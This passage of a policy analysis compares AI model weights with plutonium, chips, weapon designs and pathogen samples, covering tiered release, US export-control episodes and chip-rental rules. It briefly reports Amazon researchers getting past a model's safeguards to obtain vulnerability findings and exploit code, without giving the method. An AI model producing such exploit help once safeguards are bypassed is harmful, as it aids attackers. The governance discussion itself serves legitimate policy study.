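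Someone who wants to withhold a model should be able to show that it gives substantial help with something very harmful, perhaps after further training. The help must go beyond what people can get from the internet and the models already available, and withholding the model must keep that help from dangerous people for long enough to matter. For example, if Kimi K3 had already been better than Mistral Large 4 at every kind of hacking, withholding Large 4 would have protected few people from hackers.

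Anyone who wants to publish a model's weights should be able to show that the benefits depend on publishing them. Much research and most business use need only hosted access, but studying a model's internals or guarding against losing hosted access requires a copy of the weights. The publisher should also show that competent testers looked hard for dangerous abilities and found little. Because publication cannot be reversed, a model that nobody has tested properly does not meet this standard.

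Often neither side can prove its case. The best laboratory trial of AI help in biology, for instance, did not establish a benefit to novices but could not rule out a large one. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof, and a comparison with plutonium tends to put it on the publisher.

Used that way, the comparison assumes the danger it is supposed to establish. The IAEA can treat nearly all separated plutonium as direct-use material because any 8 kg of it has much the same physical properties, and a test explosion in 1945 proved that plutonium works in a weapon. Nothing similar is true of weights as a class. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and nearly all of them are far too weak or specialised to help with a serious attack. The fact that a file contains weights is therefore little evidence that it is dangerous.

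Plutonium is already known to be dangerous, but testers have to establish the danger of weights model by model. Supporters of the comparison could reply that the IAEA is also cautious, since it assumes that a state has made every preparation for a weapon, but that assumption is about what the holder has done, not how dangerous the material is. Once testers have shown that a model is dangerous, the comparison becomes useful. Publishing the model's weights then looks worse than handing out plutonium in one respect, because there is no limit on the number of holders.

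### Releasing models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose a graded system in which developers give wider access only to models they have shown to be safe enough. The table lists the main forms of access they discuss and what the developer still controls under each.

| Form of access | Who holds the weights | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone | Offer a corrected version |
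| Verified download | Approved researchers | Refuse applicants and set security rules |
| Sandbox | The developer or a trusted host | Watch use, block requests and end access |
| No outside access | The developer | Publish later |

Most models would stay open. A model that crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to approved researchers, much as UK Biobank restricts its medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without obtaining its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

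Government AI safety institutes would lead in setting the thresholds and designing the tests. Specialists in areas such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure would help them decide which threats to test for, and intelligence agencies could contribute secret information. The developer would then make a "safety case", a structured argument that links claims about the model's safety to evidence.

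A useful test has to cover the modified versions people could make, as well as the version the developer plans to release. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It delayed the release for more safety work, trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and published the original after judging that even these versions stayed below its danger threshold. But OpenAI set that threshold and made the judgement itself. Özcan and colleagues want common standards because another company could publish a model that OpenAI would withhold.

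*Beyond the Binary* does not say what test result should trigger withholding. One possible rule would be to withhold a model if it doubled novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task compared with the best model already public. The number of people needed in each group to detect such an effect is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, and the factor 7.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. For rates of 5 and 10 percent, *n* is about 430, so the trial would need 860 people. That is more than five times as many as took part in the 2025 biology trial. Few developers would wait for such a trial before each release, so testers would have to rely mostly on faster written and simulated tests, which are a less certain guide to what people can do in a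 laboratory.

Verified downloads can still leak. Meta had approved the researchers who received LLaMA, but the model leaked within about a week. Approval may be enough for a model whose leak would be tolerable, but if a leak would be a disaster, a sandbox is much safer because researchers never receive a copy.

The tiers also depend on developers taking part. The US government's voluntary safety review for new models apparently excludes open-weight ones, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). Testing before release matters most for these models, since the developer cannot act afterwards. Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says China would have to join for them to be effective. Otherwise people in a country with strict tests could download a model from a country without them.

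## Can governments control weights by law as they control plutonium?

Only a law can require every developer to test its models before release. Governments control plutonium much more strictly than that. An owner needs permission to hold it, must account for it, and often needs a foreign government's consent to move it. The United States has twice used export law on frontier AI models. It abandoned its control on weights before anyone had to comply, and it lifted its control on access after 18 days.

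### What the law requires of plutonium owners

In the United States, a private company may possess plutonium only under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The licence sets how much the company may hold, where, in what form and for what purpose, and the company must keep accounts and accept inspections. Possession without a licence is a crime, so police who find stolen plutonium do not have to prove that the thief planned to build anything. A 1980 convention requires its members to make nuclear theft a crime and to prosecute or extradite suspects. Since 2004, a UN Security Council resolution has required every state to secure such material and keep it from terrorists.

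Licensing does not help if the state itself wants a weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, therefore requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Other members may supply nuclear material to these states only if safeguards will cover that material. But the treaty does not ban separating plutonium or require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards. Members can also leave on three months' notice, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

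Supplier countries fill part of this gap with conditions of sale. A country that buys American reactor fuel must first sign an agreement not to reprocess the fuel or pass it to a third country without American consent. The condition also covers the plutonium that forms in the fuel. The United States gave Japan general consent to reprocess in 1988, but did not give South Korea the same consent when the two countries renewed their agreement in 2015.

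Consent rights depend on accounts that record the origin of nuclear material as well as its quantity. If American uranium makes up 60 percent of a reactor's fuel, officials count 60 percent of the resulting plutonium as subject to American consent. For a large reactor that discharges 200 kg of plutonium a year, that is 120 kg. Usually, the supplier can also demand its material back if the buyer tests a nuclear device.

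### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to bring model weights under export law in January 2025, in its last days in office. Export law requires a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added the weights of some closed models to the items that need a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, cited an intelligence assessment that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks.

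The control covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's summary. If every weight works on every word-piece, training takes roughly

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of word-pieces

A model with a trillion weights would therefore cross the threshold after about 17 trillion word-pieces of training text.

A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and officials would generally presume that an application should be denied, according to the law firm Milbank in *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025). An exception covered companies headquartered in low-risk countries, mostly close allies, as long as the weights did not go to a country under an American arms embargo.

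Published weights needed no licence. Milbank attributes this to how the government then weighed the risks and benefits of open-weight models. Under the exemption, a company would have needed permission to send a controlled file to one laboratory in India, but not to post the same file for the whole world. Few companies would give away their best product to avoid applying for a licence, so the loophole was probably small in practice. Plutonium law has no similar exemption, and an owner who offered plutonium to everyone would be committing multiple offences.

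A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as it did between 2012 and 2023, it falls to an eighth in two years. By January 2027, a developer could use about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model that had barely needed a licence in January 2025, and could export the new model without one. The bureau could have lowered the threshold, but that would also have covered weaker models trained with older methods.

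No company ever needed a licence under the rule. Compliance was due to start on 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry and allied governments had protested, mainly about the limits on chips. The government never tried to enforce a licence for weights, so the rule is poor evidence on whether one would work.

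### The order of 12 June 2026

The government next tried to control who could use a model, without regulating possession of the weights. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend their software.

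Three days later, without giving a reason, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to let any foreign national access either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter as covering any "foreign person" wherever located. That included foreigners living in the United States, unless they were permanent residents, and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

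The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover. An email address and a payment card do not reveal citizenship. Many requests also come through other companies' software, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), so an American company's account may carry requests from its foreign employees. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

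Amazon researchers had prompted the order by finding a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the order denied attackers very little. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new frontier models, because every company's safeguards have similar gaps.

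The administration blamed Anthropic's reaction more than the flaw itself. A senior official complained of the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The administration said Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. Officials could reasonably worry that a small gap might lead to a larger one, a question they could not have settled in an afternoon. But they published no evidence, and nearly all the technical detail comes from the company they were regulating.

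In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick on 18 June whether other public models had the same ability, whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what criteria the department would use to restore access. A plutonium licensee can look up the conditions for keeping a licence, whereas Anthropic had to learn its conditions in meetings.

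On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Allied countries had meanwhile lost a tool they used for cyber defence. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and public access to Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but stopped harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

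The order was more like a ban on selling a reactor's electricity to foreigners than a licence to hold plutonium. Anthropic kept the weights throughout. The order's wording would also have covered sending them abroad, but Lutnick did not require Anthropic to guard them better, count the copies or report any theft.

### Is answering a question an export?

Lawyers disagree about whether Lutnick had the power to issue the order. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he relied partly on a rule against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia and China. Yet his order covered foreigners from every country, and he identified no military use.

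A broader problem is what counts as an export. American law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so an engineer in Boston who hands a controlled design to a visiting French colleague has legally exported it to France. A user of Fable gets answers to questions but never sees the weights, the design or the source code. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, calling this a release is "a considerable stretch", since the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

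The government could answer that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation. The essay replies by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled person can work back from object code to something like the source, but the rules still don't count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Distillation has become more practical than that comparison suggests, given the size of the campaigns against Claude. Even so, the danger justifies limiting bulk collection better than it justifies banning a single question from a Canadian accountant.

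*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case for the government. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if officials think a flaw could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the details later. This is a good argument for having an emergency power, but it does not show that Congress granted one in this law.

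Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that some individual answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to make a controlled item. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, and most of their answers contain no such information. American sanctions law covers some cloud services, but it also bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

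The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Lutnick lifted it a week later, so the case stopped being urgent before a judge had to decide it. The law is clearer on the weights themselves. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving them to a foreigner is probably a release of technology. Export law therefore fits the stock of weights fairly well, but in June the government applied it to the service.

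### The November rule: controlling the chips

On 19 November 2026 the government finally removed the Diffusion Rule, including its classification for model weights, from its regulations. The replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls chips and who may rent them.

Chinese companies already needed American permission to buy the most advanced chips, but could rent them in data centres abroad. The new rule requires a licence to send such chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the bureau considers smuggling through those countries too likely. American companies operating there are exempt if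 the exporter files reports.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

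or 95 servers of eight. At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 of these chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The limit therefore gets in the way of anyone who wants to train a frontier model. It does little against someone who already has the weights, because a single server can run a trillion-weight model.

The rule resembles plutonium law more closely than either earlier attempt. As Morrison Foerster explains, the licence requirement also applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive, even if the current owner took no part in the original sale. It still applies if someone builds the chips into foreign-made equipment. The chips remain subject to American consent, much like plutonium made from American uranium, because nobody can copy either one like a file.

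Chips also remain a useful point of control after a developer publishes weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work then, but only at the right chokepoints. They can restrict how many copies of a published model a company runs at once, though not who has the file.

### What happened to controls on encryption

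Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. The best-known case is encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it.

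Export controls failed to stop people who wanted to share encryption for free. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a program that gave ordinary people strong encryption. Friends put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years, then dropped the case. Printed books did not need a licence, so in 1997 PGP's supporters printed the source code of a new version, shipped the books to Europe and scanned them into a computer.

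But large companies mostly obeyed the export rules. They could easily get export permission only for products with short keys, typically 40 bits long, so the web browser company Netscape sold a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to find one by trying the possible values in turn on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values, far too many for anyone to try.

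For most of the 1990s, many people outside the United States used weak encryption because the best-known products contained it. Intelligence agencies presumably valued this. But anyone who had a strong reason to hide messages could download PGP, while ordinary shoppers and businesses got the weaker protection. Foreign companies also began to sell strong encryption products. In January 2000 the government gave up most of the controls, but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption.

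Frontier weights are easier to control than PGP in one important respect. One programmer could write PGP on a home computer from published mathematics, but only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and courts can reach their offices, bank accounts and staff. Netscape's compliance suggests that such companies obey even rules they dislike, and Anthropic switched off its best models within hours.

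The June order is also a reason to doubt the claim in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that access to a hosted model may be harder to regulate than software. Stopping access was easy because one company controlled all of it, but it was hard to stop foreigners without stopping everyone else. A provider could solve much of that problem by checking customers' identities in advance, though customers would lose some privacy and convenience.

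The comparison with PGP becomes accurate once someone publishes the weights, because the file then spreads in the same way and a law that binds the developer can no longer control it. Foreign developers weaken the control even before publication. Netscape's customers could eventually buy strong encryption from other countries, and people who cannot get an American model can download a Chinese one that is about half a year behind. American controls on weights could therefore probably delay access to comparable models by months. Controls on encryption kept mass-market products weak for several years, but foreign competitors were then further behind in selling software.

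### Which legal tools carry over?

| Legal tool | Use with plutonium | Use with model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to possess | Required above very small amounts | Possible for the few frontier developers, if the law can define which models count |
| Crime of unlicensed possession | Police need only find the material | Workable for secret weights, but not once thousands of people have downloaded them |
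| Duty to report theft | Owner reports a shortage or break-in | Carries over, but only helps if the owner notices the copying |
| Safeguards based on accounts | Inspectors compare books with measurements | Does not carry over, except to chips |
| Supplier's consent to transfer | Follows the material and what it produces | Enforceable while the supplier controls the machines |
| Return after a breach | Supplier takes the material back | Supplier can end hosted access but cannot recover a file |

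A licence to possess weights would go further than either American attempt. The Diffusion Rule would have regulated exports, so a company could have trained any model and kept the weights on an unprotected server in the United States. A licence could make security a condition of holding weights, as licences for plutonium do.

The hard part is deciding which weights need a licence, because training compute is only a rough guide to danger. Lawmakers could use compute to decide which models a developer must test, and the test results to decide which weights need a licence. This process would be slower and easier to dispute than weighing a can of plutonium. It would also need published criteria and a right of appeal, both of which Anthropic lacked in June.

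Courts might also object to a ban on publishing weights. Around 2000, two federal appeals courts held in cases about encryption that source code is speech, although one later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. A judge might treat weights differently, since people cannot read them as they read source code. American law restricts some information about nuclear weapons, but controls on plutonium itself do not raise a free-speech question.

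Consent rights over the products of supplied material would be especially hard to apply to model weights. A government could write a licence that covered any model distilled from a controlled one, just as American consent rights cover plutonium formed in American fuel. But a reactor's plutonium is attributed to suppliers according to their shares of the fuel, and that method does not work for a model trained on a hundred million answers from Claude, some from GPT and trillions of tokens from the web. A provider may be able to show that distillation occurred, but not how much of the new model's ability came from it.

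US licensing rules would also not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot or Z.ai. Nuclear suppliers faced a similar problem after India tested a device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. They agreed on common export conditions, and the Soviet Union took part despite the Cold War because it did not want more nuclear powers either. A similar agreement on weights would have to include China, and each member would have to stop its own companies from publishing models above an agreed level of danger. It would also be easier to undo, because one developer outside it could supply everyone by publishing its weights, while a country outside the nuclear agreement can supply only the buyers it chooses.

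## Is anything else in AI a closer match for plutonium?

AI chips are closer to plutonium than model weights are in scarcity and in how easily they can be counted. Chip suppliers, like nuclear suppliers, can set conditions on what they sell because their customers cannot copy it. But a chip does no harm until someone trains or runs a model on it, so it is more like the machinery that makes weapon material than the material itself. Weights are more similar to some things outside the nuclear field, especially the dangerous pathogens that laboratories keep in freezers.

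### Chips as the nuclear material

Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are the easiest input to AI for governments to control. Large-scale AI development uses so many chips and so much electricity that outsiders can detect it. A chip's owner can keep others from using it, and officials can count chips and measure their speed. Few companies can make chips, and some steps in making an advanced AI chip depend on a single company. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

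Chips even have something like a significant quantity, though it depends on how long the holder can wait. The time a training run takes is

time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second)

An Nvidia H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The table shows how long different numbers of these chips would take to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, and how much their servers would weigh at about 130 kg for every eight chips.

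| Chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Weight of the servers |
|---|---|---|
| 760 | 10 years | 12 tonnes |
| 8,000 | 1 year | 130 tonnes |
| 32,000 | 3 months | 520 tonnes |
| 100,000 | 1 month | 1,600 tonnes |

Nobody could steal 520 tonnes of servers in one night, so governments worry more about smugglers who divert shipments and customers who rent chips through other companies. The number of chips that counts as dangerous also shrinks over time. If training methods keep improving as they did between 2012 and 2023, in two years 4,000 of the same chips could do in three months what takes 32,000 today. The IAEA's figure for plutonium, by contrast, has been 8 kg for decades. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review their thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.

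A nuclear explosion uses up or scatters its plutonium, but chips that have finished training one model can start training another the same day. Seizing the chips then would prevent the next training run but would not remove the model they already produced.

Inspecting chips also reveals little about what their owner intends, because the same chips can be used to train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or help forecast the weather. An inspector can learn much more about the likely purpose of uranium by measuring a sample, since reactor fuel usually contains less than 5 percent uranium-235 and weapons use about 90 percent.

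AI chips also don't give off radiation. Afina and Lewis (2023) point out in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that nuclear materials have unique signatures and that inspectors can find the tiniest traces of them. Sastry and colleagues accept that chips are harder to detect at ports, and that inspectors could not use the methods they use to track uranium.

Electricity use is a partial substitute. The 32,000 chips in the table would draw at least 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide but no longer unusual for a data centre. An outsider could infer from this that many computers were present, but not what they were doing. Larger runs would stand out more. Belfield calculated in 2024 that a frontier training run in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts, about the output of the largest nuclear power stations.

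Belfield also describes a way to catch undeclared training on chips that inspectors already know about. An auditor sends a mathematical challenge to chips chosen at random. A chip busy with a secret training run will answer late, so the auditor learns that it was busy but not what it was computing. The method can't catch training on smuggled chips, because they would never receive the challenge.

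Analysts disagree about how long chips will stay scarce. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the security scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn accept that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. They consider this lead temporary, because export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop alternatives. They also point to large-scale smuggling. Nuclear controls have been evaded too. From the 1980s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The controls still made it slower and more expensive for other countries to get weapons, so smuggling is a better reason to doubt that chip controls will last than to oppose having them.

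### Why training resembles enrichment

Sastry and colleagues use uranium instead of plutonium in their nuclear analogy. Miners extract uranium ore, and a mill turns it into a concentrate called yellowcake. After further processing, an enrichment plant increases the share of uranium-235 to produce low-enriched uranium for reactors or, with more enrichment, highly enriched uranium for weapons.

| Nuclear step | AI step |
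|---|---|
| Mining ore and making yellowcake | Making chips |
| Enrichment | Training |
| Low-enriched uranium | Model below a chosen level of capability |
| Highly enriched uranium | Model above that level |

Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, inspectors can monitor both, and their products have peaceful and harmful uses. But uranium passes through an enrichment plant, while a chip stays in place and processes data. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this difference in a footnote that compares a chip to a centrifuge, the spinning machine that separates the isotopes, and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

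With that correction, the weights, not the chips, correspond to the fissile material, because both are the end product. Plutonium would occupy the same place as highly enriched uranium, so the analogy supports comparing plutonium with weights, even though Sastry and colleagues use it to argue for controlling chips.

Governments control nuclear machinery as well as the material it makes. They track breakout time, the shortest time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and gave up most of its enriched uranium. American officials estimated that this lengthened its breakout time from two or three months to about a year. A limit on chips would work in much the same way, since someone with a quarter as many chips would need four times as long to train a given model.

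The similarity ends once someone else obtains the product. A state that obtained one weapon's worth of enriched uranium from abroad would still need centrifuges to produce a second, but a state that obtained a copy of a model would not need to train that model again. Sastry and colleagues admit that there are "no obvious parallels" in nuclear proliferation to the release of model weights, and that a release could undermine controls on chips. They concluded in early 2024 that governments should act before capable weights became widely available. Developers have since published many such models, so that advice is too late for models more than about half a year behind the frontier.

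### Weights as a secret weapon design

A weapon design is information, so a thief can copy it without removing anything from the owner's files. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats certain information about nuclear weapons as classified from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a secret document. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson examine whether the doctrine could cover AI models in *AI “Born Secret”?*.

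The leading case began in 1979, when the writer Howard Morland used interviews and other public sources to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions. The Progressive magazine planned to publish his article, and the Department of Energy sued to stop it. Officials accepted that the individual facts were public, but argued that nobody had combined certain concepts before. The judge reluctantly blocked publication. About six months later, while the magazine was appealing, a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped the case, and The Progressive published the article in November.

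A model can combine public facts much as Morland did, and Zhang and Henderson think a court might well treat a model's instructions for building a bomb as restricted data. For the weights, they distinguish between open and closed models. If people could retrieve restricted information from published weights, the weights themselves might have been restricted data ever since training put the information there. If a company kept the weights and reliably filtered the answers, perhaps only the answers would count as restricted data.

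The doctrine would let the government act before a developer published a model, a power that export law did not clearly provide in the dispute over Anthropic's Fable. Under the Act, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who "is about to" break it. But the Act covers only nuclear information, so it would not apply to a model that was excellent at hacking or virology and produced no restricted nuclear information. A developer might also break the law without knowing it, because the rules defining restricted data are partly secret. Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to publish thresholds and help companies test their models.

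John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources in 1976. He wanted to show that almost any intelligent person could do so, and that the government therefore had to guard plutonium better. Sastry and colleagues cite studies of past weapons programmes which suggest that a design alone is often not enough to build a weapon. A stolen model, by contrast, needs only a computer to help with hacking.

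In one way, though, weights are easier to keep secret than a weapon design, because nobody can memorise them. A scientist can remember the main ideas of a design and explain them to someone else, but reading out a trillion weights at one per second would take about 32,000 years. Weights have to leave on a drive or through a cable, and the owner has some control over both.

A stolen hacking tool is a closer match for model weights than a bomb design is. In April 2017 an anonymous group published EternalBlue online, a program the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed to break into computers through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May criminals or state hackers used EternalBlue in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health trusts in England. The NSA still had its own copy but could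 not recall anyone else's. The tool became less useful as people installed the fix, whereas a model good enough to find new flaws would stay useful for longer.

### Weights as a pathogen sample

Someone who wants to grow a bacterium needs only a trace of it to start with. The harmless strains of E. coli that laboratories use can double about every half hour in good conditions, so a single cell could become

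2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion cells

in 20 hours. Viruses multiply too, inside living cells. The amount that a thief takes therefore tells investigators very little about the danger, just as one stolen copy of a model's weights is as serious as a hundred.

Material accountancy fails for pathogens for the same reason it fails for weights. After the anthrax letters of 2001, American regulators required laboratories to keep detailed inventories of dangerous pathogens. In 2009 the US National Research Council advised against counting vials or measuring quantities, because living samples can replicate. It recommended controlling access to the samples instead, much as AI companies do with access logs and two-person approval.

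Smallpox shows how difficult it is to eliminate something that people can copy. After vaccination wiped out the disease in the late 1970s, the World Health Organization asked laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over. By 1984 only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, said they still had any. Then in July 2014 a scientist clearing out a cold room near Washington found six forgotten vials from the 1950s labelled as smallpox. At least two contained live virus. The declarations had been wrong for thirty years, although nobody had lied. An AI company trying to delete an old model could similarly overlook a backup.

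Even complete destruction might not be enough, because skilled people can turn some published genomes back into viruses. Scientists published the genome of smallpox in the 1990s, and in 2017 Canadian researchers revealed that they had rebuilt a related virus, horsepox, from DNA ordered by post. Companies that make DNA to order have become an important point of control, as chip makers are for AI.

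The comparison also has limits. Contagious pathogens can spread through people who don't know they carry them, while weights spread only when a person or program copies them. Living samples need care and can die. Many dangerous pathogens occur in nature, so locking up every laboratory sample would not remove the source. Few people outside research and medicine need access to these pathogens, while hundreds of millions use AI models, so people would lose much more if only a few laboratories could hold each model than they would under the same rule for smallpox.

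Belfield notes that some AI companies grade their models by "AI Safety Levels", named after the biosafety levels that laboratories use. Klyman and Piliero suggest holding developers of potentially dangerous models to standards like those for gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. They also see the Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty banning such weapons, as a possible template.

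The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. It has no inspection agency, as Klyman and Piliero acknowledge, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. Pathogens are hard to verify for much the same reasons as model weights, so it is not surprising that states have built much weaker international controls for pathogens than for plutonium.

### How the five compare

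The table applies the six properties from the beginning to all five. "Secret design" means a nuclear weapon design.

| Property | Plutonium | Weights | Chips | Secret design | Pathogen sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the holder still needs | Specialists, a workshop and other weapon parts | A server, plus a laboratory for biology | A model, or the data and skill to train one | Nuclear material and everything else | A laboratory and skill |
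| Scarcity | One holder at a time | Unlimited copies | One holder at a time | Unlimited copies, and others can rediscover it | Grows from a trace |
| Useful measure of danger | Kilograms | None agreed | Number and speed | None | None, since quantity matters little |
| How long the danger lasts | Thousands of years | Months as a leading model, longer against weak defences | A few years | Decades | Decades in a freezer, less with a good vaccine |
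| Ease of guarding | Can stay in a vault | Must serve customers | Bulky, but in constant use | People can remember it | Easy to carry and hard to detect |
| Benefits without holding it | Uranium-fuelled reactors | Hosted access | Renting by the hour | Hardly any benefits to share | Vaccines and research results |

Chips are the closest match for plutonium in scarcity and ease of measurement, the properties that accountancy depends on. However, they differ from it most in readiness for harmful use, which is the main reason plutonium is guarded so closely. A government that relies on accounting for chips as it would for plutonium will therefore have accurate records of something that is not itself dangerous.

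Weights and pathogens are similar in scarcity and measurement, but pathogens stay dangerous longer, because a model loses much of its advantage to its successors while an old virus remains just as deadly when a newer one appears. The table also treats each category as uniform, which is fair for plutonium but wrong for weights and pathogens, since most models and most microbes are harmless.

### Does an analogy need similarity?

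Many people compare AI with nuclear technology without having a particular material in mind. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, observes that nuclear weapons have become the dominant analogy for AI, ahead of electricity, the Industrial Revolution and at least fifty others. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop advanced AI. Others cite the same history as a reason to slow down.

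*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. These works cover the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The paper's main finding is that many uses of the analogy do not require the two technologies to be alike.

Researchers have borrowed concepts from the nuclear field to study AI. One group combined theories of nuclear arms races and patent races, and found that investment in safety can sometimes increase risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Nuclear history also contains warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it seemed designed to preserve American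 dominance, and some writers conclude that China would reject an AI agreement for the same reason. Hatz adds that the plan makes equally ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss, since great powers once took such an idea seriously.

The finding is a good answer to critics who think listing differences is enough to dismiss a comparison. If a nuclear policy would fail for AI because weights can be copied, working that out is useful. But Hatz included only works that used a nuclear case to make recommendations, so the review can show how researchers use the analogy, but not whether it leads them to better policies than a different analogy would.

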